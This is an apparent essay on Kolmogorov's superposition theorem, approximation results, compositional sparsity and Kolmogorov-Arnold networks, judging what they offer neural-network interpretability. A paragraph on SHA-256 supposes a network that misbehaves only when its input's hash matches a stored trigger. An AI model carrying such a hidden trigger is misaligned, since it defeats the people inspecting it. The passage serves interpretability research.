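Poggio and Girosi objected first to the roughness of the inner functions. A network that learns from examples can give sensible answers for new inputs only if nearby inputs usually have similar outputs. Their example of a task without this property is a telephone directory, where knowing a thousand names and numbers does not help anyone guess the next number. They compare the inner functions to "hashing" functions, which programmers use to scatter records over a table. Roughness also makes a network sensitive to noise. On the grid of 100 × 100 boxes, rounding a hidden sum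 to three decimal places would be enough to confuse about five boxes with one another.

Their other objection was that Kolmogorov's outer function g is new for every f, whereas useful networks have units of a fixed type and adjustable weights. They add that g takes at least as many bits to describe as f, which follows from the count. Anyone hoping to understand f through g therefore has at least as much to read as they would by studying f directly.

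Poggio and Girosi were more cautious about g, writing that little was known about how rough it must be and that it might or might not be smooth, even for a differentiable f. The count partly answers the question, because it limits the exponent of g to 1/2 for some functions of two variables with bounded slopes, but it does not rule out a smooth g for a particular f. Poggio and Girosi also accepted that networks can represent functions approximately, and spent most of the memo developing one such representation.

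### Kurkova's reply

Kurkova answered that a network only needs to approximate f, and that this removes both difficulties. The wild functions in Kolmogorov's proof are limits of simpler ones. At any finite stage, an inner function only has to take certain values on finitely many intervals, and between them it can take almost any values within bounds. A sum of sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped steps, can approximate such a staircase-like function as closely as we like. Sums of sigmoids can also approximate the outer functions, with f determining the heights of the steps. Ordinary network layers with adjustable weights can compute both approximations.

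She acknowledged that other mathematicians had already proved approximation theorems for networks with fewer layers. But their proofs were indirect, whereas hers followed Kolmogorov's construction and allowed her to count the units. For n variables she estimated

nm(m + 1) units in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)ⁿ in the second.

The number m grows as the permitted error shrinks and also depends on how quickly f changes. For a function with bounded slopes, the error is of order 1/m, according to *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*.

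For two variables, m = 10 gives 220 units in the first hidden layer and 12,100 in the second. m = 100 gives 20,200 and about 102 million, with more than a trillion connections between the two layers. By the count, about 10,000 bits would be enough for an error of 0.01. Kolmogorov's exact formula has only fifteen one-variable functions for n = 2, so the approximation replaces a few very wild functions with a huge number of tame units.

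Some such tradeoff is unavoidable, because the parts could not store enough bits if their number and slopes stayed below fixed limits as the error shrank. Kurkova's sigmoids are smooth for any given error, but they have to become more numerous, steeper or both as the required accuracy increases. Ismayilova and Ismailov describe a different tradeoff made by Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich, who kept the number of neurons independent of the error and gave algorithms that compute the one-variable functions to any required accuracy, but admitted that these algorithms were too complicated for practical use.

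Kurkova answered part of the 1989 critique. She showed that a network of standard units can follow Kolmogorov's plan, which answers the complaint that g has no adjustable parameters. Her staircases also help with noise in the inputs, because a small change in x usually leaves the address the same. However, errors in the hidden sums can still lead to the wrong entry, and the entries still contain as much information as f. She also did not cover learning from examples. If every box has its own entry, a learner needs an example from every box unless something else about the network makes it use neighbouring entries. Her construction replaces rough functions with a large network, which is little easier to understand.

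### Passing smoothness to the outer function

In *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, Johannes Schmidt-Hieber does the opposite of Fridman and moves the roughness into the inner function. He lets the inner function be discontinuous so that the outer function can inherit some of the smoothness of f.

He starts from the digit code in the previous section, which interleaves the digits of x and y. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, but if we assign their digits alternately to x and y, we get two points on opposite edges of the square. An outer function that takes this code as input must jump at that number even if f does not jump.

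He removes the problem by replacing every binary digit 1 with a 2 and reading the result in base three. The codes now belong to the Cantor set, the numbers between 0 and 1 that we can write in base three using only the digits 0 and 2. The two troublesome codes become 0.0222… = 1/3 and 0.2000… = 2/3, with a wide gap between them. Two codes are now close together only if their first several digits agree, so the points they stand for are also close together.

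For x = 0.75 and y = 0.45, the binary expansions start 0.1100 and 0.0111. Interleaving their digits gives 10110101. Doubling each digit and reading the result in base three gives 0.20220202, or about 0.768. The first pair of interleaved digits identifies the quarter of the square that contains the point, and each later pair identifies a quarter of the previous one, so four pairs locate the point within a box of side 1/16.

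The function g is continuous and its roughness has a known limit, but it is far from smooth. If f is Hölder continuous with exponent β, where β is at most 1, then g has exponent β log 2/(n log 3), which is about 0.32 for two variables and β = 1. In that case, if f has slopes of at most 1, changing the code by one millionth changes g by at most about 0.026. The same change would alter a function whose own slope is at most 1 by at most one millionth.

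The Cantor set has so many holes that approximating this g to within 0.01 takes only about 10,000 values, the same as the count for f. Schmidt-Hieber uses this to design a deep ReLU network of roughly the right size, without the trillion connections in Kurkova's construction.

The method has two drawbacks. First, the inner function is discontinuous, and approximating it takes up most of the network's layers. Those layers extract binary digits from the inputs in the same way for any f. Second, smoothness of f beyond the first derivative does not make g smoother. Even when f simply returns its input, g cannot have a better exponent than the one above.

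Schmidt-Hieber also gives an example of how little we may learn from knowing that a function is Lipschitz without knowing its constant. If f is constant on each box of a 16 × 16 grid, g is Lipschitz, but the bound on its slope is 13,122 times the largest value of f.

### Parts with two derivatives

All the parts of an approximate decomposition can be smooth in the ordinary sense. In *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C^2-Smoothness*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025) build one in which every inner and outer function has two continuous derivatives. They join smooth curves for the gaps to smooth curves for the blocks, and use N outer functions instead of the usual 2n + 1 to reduce the effect of the gaps.

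For a function with exponent α, the error shrinks like N^(−α). In two variables, if f has slopes of at most 1, the error is at most about 7.4/N. To guarantee an error of 0.01, we would need about 740 outer functions. Each passes through about 550,000 sampled values of f, for about 400 million samples in all. Making f smoother does not improve the rate beyond 1/N, because points that fall into gaps still cause errors of that order.

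The inner functions are smooth only in the sense that their derivatives exist. In the gaps, the slope rises to about 2N, or nearly 1,500 here, and the second derivative rises to about 2πN³, or roughly 2.5 billion. Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh claimed that their earlier construction had derivative bounds independent of N and needed only about N^(3/2) parameters in any number of dimensions. Song and colleagues object that the derivatives in the narrow gaps must grow with N. The parameter count is also doubtful, because a network must store about N² bits to reach an error of 1/N for every function of two variables with bounded slopes, and N^(3/2) parameters of moderate precision cannot hold that many.

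Sensitivity to noise is again a problem. Song and colleagues multiply each variable's inner function by a weight before adding. For five variables and N = 512, the fifth variable's weight is about 0.998 and the first's is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Rounding the hidden sum to ten decimal places would therefore erase almost all its information about the first variable.

Their construction improves on Kolmogorov's in the order of the entries. An outer function runs through the boxes row by row. For two variables, its graph is a series of cross-sections of f laid end to end, so a reader would recognise pieces of f. But the graph does not explain why f has that shape, since the published algorithm calculates a value of g by locating a box and evaluating f at its centre. Song and colleagues used the algorithm to confirm the predicted rate of convergence in two to nine dimensions. For five variables and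 N = 1,024, storing a single outer function would have taken about 10¹⁵ values.

### Is a smooth part an understandable one?

A smooth function can be as hard to understand as a wild one. The random surface from the previous section could be twice differentiable and still follow no rule. Smoothness only helps us predict a function's values between neighbouring points, which tells us very little if the points are close enough together.

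But some rough functions are easy to understand. Schmidt-Hieber's inner function jumps at infinitely many places, yet "interleave the binary digits" describes it almost completely. A threshold that switches from 0 to 1 is discontinuous, and ReLU has a corner at zero. So progress on Regularity need not bring progress on Meaning, or vice versa. A bound on derivatives is a poor test of whether someone can describe a part. It would be better to test whether a short rule describes the part, provided that the rule reveals something about f.

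For trained networks, Regularity in the sense of bounded slopes is easy to satisfy. A ReLU network is built from simple one-variable functions and addition, so it is already an exact decomposition of its own function, and Kolmogorov's theorem isn't needed to show that one exists. Vitushkin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that some functions can't be decomposed into smooth parts, and the network's function has Lipschitz parts. The difficulty is that a large language model has billions of these parts.

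Liu and colleagues assumed both smoothness and a sparse compositional structure. Vitushkin's results show that smoothness does not guarantee such a structure, since even some analytic functions cannot be decomposed into smooth functions of fewer variables. Whether a network has learned a function that can be decomposed this way depends on the task and the training.

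## How many parts a decomposition needs

The Size premise holds for a large language model only if the model has a decomposition with far fewer parts than the billions it is built from. We start with Boolean functions because we can count them. A Boolean function takes n bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit.

### Four sizes for one function

Any Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs. We list the inputs for which the function equals 1, write one AND to recognise each input, and join the ANDs with an OR. Poggio and Girosi point out that a network with one hidden layer of threshold units can represent any Boolean function this way. It is therefore much easier to prove that a decomposition exists here than in Kolmogorov's setting.

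The number of ANDs can grow exponentially with the number of bits. The *parity* of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every AND in the formula has to include all n bits and is true for only one input. Half of the 2^n possible inputs have odd parity, so the formula needs 2^(n−1) ANDs. With XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, n − 1 gates are enough. The first gate combines two bits, and each later gate adds one more.

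The number of parts needed depends on the kind of part. A threshold unit can detect whether at least k of the n bits are 1. If we use one such unit for each k from 1 to n, we get the parity by adding the outputs for odd k and subtracting those for even k. A single cosine unit is also enough, since (1 − cos(πs))/2 equals 1 when the sum s of the bits is odd and 0 when it is even.

| Kind of part | Parts for 3 bits | Parts for 20 bits |
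|---|---|---|
| ANDs, joined by one OR | 4 | 524,288 |
| Threshold units in one layer | 3 | 20 |
| XOR gates | 2 | 19 |
| Cosine units | 1 | 1 |

The number of parts a decomposition needs depends on which parts are permitted. Johan Håstad proved that circuits of small fixed depth need exponentially many gates to compute parity if the gates are AND, OR and NOT, but one layer of about n threshold or ReLU units computes the parity of n bits exactly. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) states that a deep network can represent parity with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one, and connects this with Håstad's theorem. That exponential gap does not exist for the units in neural networks.

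### Most Boolean functions need huge circuits

In 1949 Claude Shannon used a counting argument to show that some Boolean functions have no small circuit of two-input gates, whichever gates we choose.

There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, because we can choose the output separately for each of the 2^n inputs. To specify a circuit with s gates, we choose for each gate one of 16 functions and two inputs from the n bits and the outputs of the s gates. This gives at most (16(n + s)²)^s circuits.

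There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits but only about 2^830,000 circuits with 25,000 gates, so almost every such function needs more than 25,000 gates. Parity needs 19. In general, almost every function of n bits needs more than about 2^n/(2n) gates. Allowing three or four inputs per gate changes the numbers, but the number of gates needed still grows exponentially with n. This argument is the Boolean counterpart of the entropy count behind Vitushkin's theorem, and like that count, it gives no example of a difficult function.

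A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 bits. By this count, almost every yes-or-no question about such images needs more than 10^232 gates. Quite small networks can recognise handwritten digits at this resolution, so "is this a 7?" must be one of the rare exceptions. A theorem that covers all functions cannot explain why this question is an exception.

### What universal approximation leaves out

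The universal approximation theorem is one of these general theorems. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues all published proofs in 1989. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, considers any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any function φ that is continuous, bounded and increasing but not constant. For every margin of error there are a whole number N and constants c, w and θ such that

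Σ_i c_i φ( Σ_j w_ij x_j − θ_i ), with i running from 1 to N,

stays within the margin of f throughout the region.

The theorem puts no limit on N, but Funahashi's proof gives some idea of how large it can become. He uses the Fourier transform to write f as a combination of waves, then builds each wave from bumps, where a bump is the difference between two shifted copies of φ. This gives an integral over all weights and thresholds, which he replaces with a finite sum over a grid. Each grid point contributes two hidden units. With eight inputs and ten grid points for each weight and for the threshold, the network has two billion hidden units.

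The proof also doesn't support Uniqueness or Meaning. Shifting the grid slightly gives different hidden units with much the same accuracy. The hidden units depend on the function f only through the range and spacing of the grid, and the output weights c contain all other information about f. Kolmogorov's construction similarly puts the information about f in the outer functions rather than the inner ones.

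The proof also doesn't show that a network can learn these weights, because Funahashi calculates them from the Fourier transform of f, whereas a learner has only examples. He suggested that future work should study whether networks with more layers could achieve the same accuracy with fewer units or connections.

### A few parts that can hold anything

At the opposite extreme, a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus proved this in 1999. Yarotsky (2021) gives their result for d inputs in *Elementary superexpressive activations*. The second hidden layer has 6d + 3 units, each of which reads 3d units in the first. For two inputs, the second layer has 15 units reading six each. Only the weights change when we change the function or ask for more accuracy. All the units use the same activation function, which is smooth and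 increasing.

The method builds all the approximations it might need into the activation function. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains a simple version. We take an infinite list of polynomials that includes one arbitrarily close to any given continuous function of one variable. The activation function σ follows the first polynomial on one interval, the second on another, and so on, with straight lines in between. To approximate a one-variable function, we choose a close polynomial from the list and shift the input to its interval. This takes only one unit, whose threshold specifies which polynomial to use. Kolmogorov's theorem extends the method to several variables.

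The position can be a very long number. As we saw in the previous section, specifying a function of two variables to within 0.01 can take about 10,000 bits, so positions in even the shortest possible list would have about 3,000 digits, ignoring constants.

Yarotsky calls activation functions *superexpressive* if they let a fixed network do this, and he shows that sine and arcsine together are enough. In a related construction, he numbers the boxes of a grid, much as Kolmogorov's proof does, and stores the value of f for every box in two weights. The first weight gives each box n its own number a_n. The second, s, multiplies each a_n, and the fractional part of s·a_n, scaled to the range of f, is the value for box n.

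Suppose we have two boxes, with a₁ = √2 and a₂ = √3, and want to store 0.30 and 0.85. Choosing s = 8 gives s·a₁ ≈ 11.314 and s·a₂ ≈ 13.856, whose fractional parts are close to the targets. Choosing s = 9 would store 0.728 and 0.588 instead. If the a_n are linearly independent over the rationals, some s brings the fractional parts as close as we like to any list of target values. But finding that s takes a long search. For 10,000 boxes and an accuracy of 0.01, we should expect s to have about 17,000 digits.

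*NeuronSeek* (2025) makes a similar point about an earlier construction. That construction has a fixed number of parameters, but one of them grows as the error shrinks, so the network still needs more memory. *NeuronSeek* offers a construction that also limits the parameters' magnitude. By the counting argument, its parameters must then have more digits after the decimal point as the error shrinks.

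Later work has made these networks more explicit. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) cites a network for d inputs with depth 11 and width 36d(2d + 1), which is 360 for two inputs. It also cites a ReLU network with fixed weights that can approximate any continuous function if its input includes an encoding of that function. Studying the weights could not tell us which function the network was computing. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) shows that a network of fixed size can approximate both the values and the derivatives of a smooth function, even if the activation function has derivatives of every order.

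These networks therefore satisfy Size if we count parts, and each part is smooth if we ignore the enormous weights. But we would learn little about f from a 17,000-digit number. A fairer measure of size is the number of bits we need to describe all the parts, including their parameters.

It is harder to hide information in ordinary networks. Yarotsky proves that most activation functions in practical use are not superexpressive, because they limit how often the output of a network of fixed size can oscillate, whatever its weights. For example, the graph of a one-input ReLU network of fixed size can have only a limited number of corners, so the network needs more units to follow a more complicated function.

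### Trees of two-variable functions

The outlook is much better if we assume that f has a suitable structure. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, study functions such as

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃( h₂₁( h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₂₂( h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈) ) ).

This function is a tree with seven nodes, each of which combines two numbers. Suppose that every node has m bounded derivatives. To reach an error of e, a deep network with the same tree structure needs about

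(n − 1)·e^(−2/m) units,

whereas a shallow network, with only one hidden layer, needs about

e^(−n/m) units

if we know nothing about f except that it has n variables and m bounded derivatives. For n = 8, m = 2 and e = 0.1, the deep network needs 7 × 10 = 70 units and the shallow one 10^4 = 10,000. The table ignores constant factors.

| Variables n | Error e | Deep network, m = 2 | Shallow network, m = 2 |
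|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 70 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 700 | 100 million |
| 16 | 0.1 | 150 | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9,990 | 10^500 |

In the proof, a small shallow network approximates each of the n − 1 nodes. Each node has two variables, so this takes about e^(−2/m) units per node. We also have to check that errors do not grow too much on their way up the tree. If no node magnifies the errors in its inputs, the three levels of the eight-variable tree turn an error of e at each node into at most 3e at the output. To keep the final error below 0.1, each node must be three times as accurate, which raises the estimate from 70 units to 210, still far below 10,000.

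The figure for shallow networks is a lower bound for the worst function with m derivatives, which need not be a tree, so the comparison does not prove that every tree is difficult for a shallow network. For example, the sum of eight numbers is a tree, and a shallow network computes it easily. The lower bound also assumes that a small change in f causes only a small change in the weights. The superexpressive networks violate this assumption, because a slight change in the values of f can require a completely different s.

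Matus Telgarsky proved that deep networks need fewer units than shallow ones for some functions that go up and down many times. A tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, takes two ReLU units. Feeding its output into another tent gives two peaks, and ten tents in a row give 512 peaks with only 20 units. The resulting function has 1,023 corners. Each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one corner, so a shallow network needs at least 1,023 units to produce the function exactly. The deep network is also much easier to explain, because "apply the tent ten times" describes it completely.

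This is the strongest mathematical support for Size so far. If a function has the right structure, a network can represent it with few parts that each depend on few variables. But the structure is an assumption of the theorem. Poggio and his collaborators have tried to show that nearly every function of practical interest has this structure.

### Is every computable function compositionally sparse?

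*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) claims that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, and *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition and a proof. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if we can build it from parts that each depend on at most some fixed number of variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a power of d. A calculation is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

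Danhofer and colleagues start from a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and rewrites one cell of a tape at a time. A cell's contents after one step depend only on that cell, its neighbours and the machine's internal state at the head. We can therefore unroll the calculation into a circuit of small blocks, one for each cell at each step. A calculation of 1,000 steps gives at most about a million blocks, and more efficient constructions need fewer. If a gate has many inputs, they replace it with a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 two-input ANDs.

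The proof is correct, but "no faster than a power of d" still allows a very large number of parts. With 1,000 inputs, for example, d³ is a billion. A trained network is already a decomposition of this kind, since it computes its output efficiently using multiplications, additions and ReLUs, and the theorem does not guarantee a smaller one.

The parts from the proof are uninformative, just as Kolmogorov's inner functions are. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. If we unroll a universal machine, its blocks follow the same rule for every function, and the program on the initial tape contains all the information about f.

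Another difficulty in combining this theorem with the one about trees is that the nodes of a tree are smooth functions of real numbers, while the gates of a circuit work on bits. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) deals with this by rounding the inputs to a fixed number of bits, building a circuit for that precision, and replacing each gate with a small group of neurons. This gives a network of reasonable size, but its parts are still logic gates, and it needs its inputs in binary form.

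Poggio and colleagues had been more cautious in 2016. They observed that every function is approximately compositional in a broad sense, because we can approximate it by a polynomial and calculate the polynomial in simple steps. They added that this doesn't guarantee an efficient deep network, and that it was unclear why practical problems should have the more useful tree structure they described. One of their conjectures was that the wiring of the human brain leads people to ask questions with this structure.

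Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, applies the newer theorem to all AI systems. He argues that because these systems run on digital computers, the functions they compute must be compositionally sparse, "even if that structure is not explicit in the trained architecture". He also makes the testable prediction that each row and column of weights in a transformer's MLP layers should have only a few important entries, however wide the layers are. Engineers should therefore be able to delete most of the weights with little loss of performance, and he mentions evidence that they can remove up to 99% in some cases.

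Such results would be evidence about trained networks, but the prediction does not follow from the theorem. A row with 1,000 nonzero weights computes a sum of 1,000 products, which takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, each with two inputs. A layer with no zero weights is therefore already compositionally sparse by the definition of Danhofer and colleagues. If trained transformers have sparse weights, the explanation must involve their training or their task.

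### A hash has few parts and little meaning

A cryptographic hash function turns a message into a short string of bits that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used one, processes messages in 512-bit blocks. For each block, it updates eight 32-bit words over 64 rounds, using XOR, AND, NOT, bit shifts, bit rotations and addition. In one step, for example, each bit of one word determines which of two other words supplies the corresponding output bit.

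A circuit that computes SHA-256 for one block needs somewhat more than 100,000 two-input gates, while almost every Boolean function of 512 bits needs more than 10^151. By this standard, SHA-256 is extremely compact, and we can describe each of its steps in a sentence. But the 32-bit words halfway through the calculation do not correspond to anything about the message, such as its topic or language. Changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the result.

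SHA-256 is understandable in the sense that its specification is public and anyone who follows it can predict the output for any message. But the only known way to make that prediction is to carry out the rounds, and the best known way to find a message whose hash starts with 20 zero bits is to try about a million messages. Safety researchers often face this second kind of problem, where they start from an output and look for an input, as when they ask whether any input would make a model behave dangerously. Suppose a network misbehaved only when the hash of its input matched a stored value. Someone who found the circuit would learn that a trigger existed, which is valuable, but could not work out what it was.

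Hashes are an extreme case because people design them to be opaque, and a network trained on ordinary examples is unlikely to learn one. Danhofer and colleagues discuss a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali that no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of moderate size from examples if, as cryptographers assume, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) raises the same limitation for interpretability, noting that a deep network may be able to represent a compositionally sparse function efficiently but not learn it efficiently.

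For interpretability, this is partly good news. When training succeeds, the function probably has some structure beyond compositional sparsity, and that structure might be easier to understand than a hash. *Staircase functions* are one example. If each input is either −1 or 1, the function

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

has a first term that a network can detect on its own. Each later term adds one variable to a product that the network has already learned. The last term alone would be much harder to learn, because with random inputs it has no correlation with any smaller group of its variables. In a staircase, the intermediate results are useful before the network has learned the whole function, which gives training a reason to produce them.

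Danhofer and colleagues also show that examples of the intermediate steps make learning easier. If a learner has training data for every part of one decomposition of a function, it can learn the whole function. They suggest that text provides such data when people write out their reasoning. As evidence that language models work in steps, they cite research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". The researchers had to examine the model's activations to find this, because it could not be inferred from the function's compositional sparsity.

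### The target function and the network

Theorems about compositional sparsity describe the function a network should learn, but the network may compute that function in another way. With enough units, a shallow network can approximate the eight-variable tree as accurately as a deep one. The deep network may have a group of units that computes h₁₁(x₁, x₂), but the shallow network has no stage between its hidden units and its output where such a result could appear.

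Parity illustrates the same problem. A chain of XORs correctly describes the function, but not how the network of threshold units computes it. Each unit responds only to the number of bits that are 1, so a researcher who looked for the XOR of the first two bits would not find it in any unit.

A deep network can also use a different structure from the one we expect. Poggio and colleagues note that the network's connections only have to include the target function's tree, not match it. A densely connected network includes a huge number of trees. Even a single function can have many. For example, eight numbers can be multiplied in 315 different balanced trees, all with the same product. Mhaskar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the structure of a tree function is unique. Danhofer and colleagues list as open questions whether ordinary training can find the parts of a sparse decomposition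 without extra help, and which decomposition a network ends up with when there are several.

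## Networks designed after the theorem

We can build a network whose parts are visible from the start, instead of searching a trained network for hidden ones. The best-known attempt is the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), which is built from one-variable functions that anyone can plot. Liu and colleagues developed KANs mainly for interpretability, so KANs are a good test of how much Kolmogorov's theorem can help.

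### A KAN at work

Each connection in a KAN applies a learned curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a weight, as an ordinary network does. The curve is the sum of a fixed function, which makes training easier, and a *spline*, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly at grid points. Training adjusts the shape of the pieces with the same gradient methods used for other networks.

A list of layer sizes gives the shape of a KAN. The shape [2, 1, 1] has two inputs, one hidden node and one output, so it has three curves. These are enough for

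f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²).

For x = y = 0.5, the first two curves give 1 and 0.25. The hidden node adds them, and the third curve turns 1.25 into e^1.25, or about 3.49.

A trained KAN only approximates these curves. Suppose the first two each consist of five straight pieces that match the correct values at the grid points −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. At 0.5 they give 0.860 and 0.280. If the third curve is exact, the output is e^1.140, or 3.13. With ten pieces per curve, it is 3.36. KANs usually have cubic pieces, which are far more accurate. If the correct curves are smooth enough, doubling the number of cubic pieces makes the error bound 16 times smaller.

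### What the theorem contributes

Kolmogorov's formula is a KAN of shape [n, 2n + 1, 1] whose curves may be any continuous functions. Ziming Liu's first prototypes, in January 2024, also had two layers of curves. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, none of them did well on the scientific tasks he had in mind. His adviser Max Tegmark then suggested adding layers, and the results improved.

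An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why. They trained two KANs on the function

exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))).

One network had the shape [4, 9, 1], which is the theorem's shape for four variables and contains 45 curves. It learned rapidly oscillating functions on some connections and began to overfit as the grid became finer. The other network, with the shape [4, 2, 1, 1] and only 11 curves, learned smooth functions and reached a lower error. The theorem guarantees that 45 continuous curves can represent the target function exactly, but splines with a few dozen pieces cannot fit curves that are too irregular.

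Liu and colleagues also proved that if f is a composition of smooth one-variable functions arranged as a KAN, then splines can approximate it at a rate that does not depend on the number of variables, although the constant in the bound does. Kolmogorov's theorem does not guarantee that this assumption holds, since it provides only continuous functions in two layers, and Vitushkin's results show that it fails for some functions. Liu and colleagues call the assumption strong, and they leave open whether such representations exist for tasks like language modelling and whether training would find them.

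### From curves to a formula

To extract a formula, the user first trains a KAN that is larger than necessary. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), Liu and colleagues started with the shape [2, 5, 1], which has 15 curves. Training penalises the prediction error, the average size of each curve's output, and an entropy that measures how evenly the total size is spread over the curves. The entropy is zero if one curve accounts for the whole total and log 2, or about 0.69, if two curves account for half each.

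After training, four of the five hidden nodes contributed almost nothing. The software prunes a node unless it has at least one incoming and one outgoing curve with an average size above 0.01. Pruning left three curves. The user then compared each curve with familiar functions. For a candidate F, the software looks for constants a, b, c and d that bring cF(ax + b) + d as close as possible to the curve. After the user chose a sine, a square and an exponential, further training adjusted only the constants. The error fell to the limit of machine precision, and the result was the correct formula, with 3.14 in place of π.

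This decomposition is small, exact and readable. It also satisfies Realisation automatically, because the network computes its output with these curves. Uniqueness depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, all five hidden nodes stayed active and some of their curves were nearly the same. A weak penalty left two nodes that were almost identical apart from a minus sign, and a stronger one left a single node. Some random starting points can also leave more nodes than necessary.

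Pruning sometimes finds a better decomposition than people do. Special relativity combines two velocities u and v, measured as fractions of the speed of light, into (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues built a KAN for this formula by hand and used five layers, but pruning found one with two. In hindsight they recognised a known identity:

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(arctanh u + arctanh v).

For u = v = 0.5, each arctanh is 0.549, and tanh(1.099) gives the correct answer, 0.8. Physicists call arctanh u the *rapidity*, so the parts mean something to them, but someone who had never heard of rapidity would see only three curves. Liu and colleagues warn that very compact networks may be harder to interpret for this reason.

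### Knots and electrons

Liu and colleagues also tried KANs on research problems. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and its *signature* is an even number that stays the same however we deform the loop. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict the signature from 17 other properties of the knot, with 78% accuracy. A KAN of shape [17, 1, 14] reached 81.6% with about 200 parameters. Its plot showed directly that the signature depends mostly on three of the properties. The earlier team had found this through a separate analysis of their network.

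Turning the curves into a formula was harder. The table compares several formulas for the signature in terms of those three properties, λ, μ_r and μ_i.

| How people obtained the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians, using clues from the MLP: λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²) | 83.1% |
| KAN of shape [3, 1] | 62.6% |
| KAN of shape [3, 1, 1] | 71.9% |
| KAN of shape [3, 2, 1] | 84.0% |
| KAN of shape [3, 2, 1], refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |

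The most accurate formula nests sines, tangents and exponentials and has more than twenty numerical constants. The last formula closely resembles the mathematicians' formula, but only because Liu and colleagues assumed a ratio of polynomials. They also trained 200 KANs to look for other relations between knot properties but, as they acknowledge, found only known ones.

The physics problem was to find the boundary between electron states that spread through a material and states that stay in one place. The data came from simulated models with known boundaries. For one model, the true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. Dropping small terms from the KAN's formula and dividing by a constant gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0, which has the right form but inexact constants.

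For a harder model, with the boundary E + exp(p) − λ cosh(p) = 0, the automatic procedure gave a long formula full of sines and arctangents. It looks nothing like the true formula, yet it classified 97.1% of states correctly, compared with 98.6% for the true one. A user who guessed some of the functions could get shorter formulas with accuracies between 95.4% and 97.7%, but none was the true one.

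All these problems have fewer than 20 inputs. Liu and colleagues also trained KANs to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. A KAN of shape [784, 100, 10] reached 98.2% accuracy, against 97.9% for an MLP of the same shape. The KAN took over seven minutes to train and the MLP took eight seconds. They give no formula for this KAN. It has 79,400 curves, so looking at each one for a minute would take about 1,300 hours.

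### Are KANs a new kind of network?

Vikas Dhiman, who reviewed the paper by Liu and colleagues, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the theorem is "basically unused" in the paper and that KANs are MLPs with splines as activation functions. He added that if KANs could escape the usual difficulties of functions with many variables, MLPs could too. Liu and colleagues accept that KANs can be rewritten as MLPs and vice versa, and call this criticism reasonable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* claims only that the theorem inspired the design.

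Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, work out the translation for curves made of straight pieces. Each corner in a curve becomes one ReLU unit. For example, the five-piece approximation of y² above has slopes of −1.6, −0.8, 0, 0.8 and 1.6, so the slope rises by 0.8 at each corner. Between −1 and 1, the curve equals

1 − 1.6(y + 1) + 0.8(ReLU(y + 0.6) + ReLU(y + 0.2) + ReLU(y − 0.2) + ReLU(y − 0.6)).

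At y = 0.5 this gives 0.28, as before. A KAN with ten nodes per layer and five pieces per curve becomes a ReLU network with up to 500 units per layer, and most of its weights are zero.

The opposite translation is simpler, because a ReLU network becomes a KAN with the same depth and width, in which no curve has more than two pieces. Schoots and colleagues suggest that people could train a ReLU network, then translate it to benefit from the KAN's greater interpretability. But the translated curves are only straight lines and multiples of ReLU, so plotting them shows nothing that wasn't already in the weights. Any gain in legibility has to come from training and pruning. Schoots and colleagues also caution that a one-variable function can itself be very complex, with many pieces and repeated rises and falls.

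Two networks that can represent the same functions may still learn different ones. Actor, Harper and colleagues (2025) treat the spline form of a KAN as a change of coordinates for an MLP with several channels. In these coordinates, adjusting one coefficient changes a curve only locally. They found that training became faster and more accurate in these coordinates. This advantage comes from the splines and does not depend on Kolmogorov's theorem.

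### Simple parts, complicated wiring

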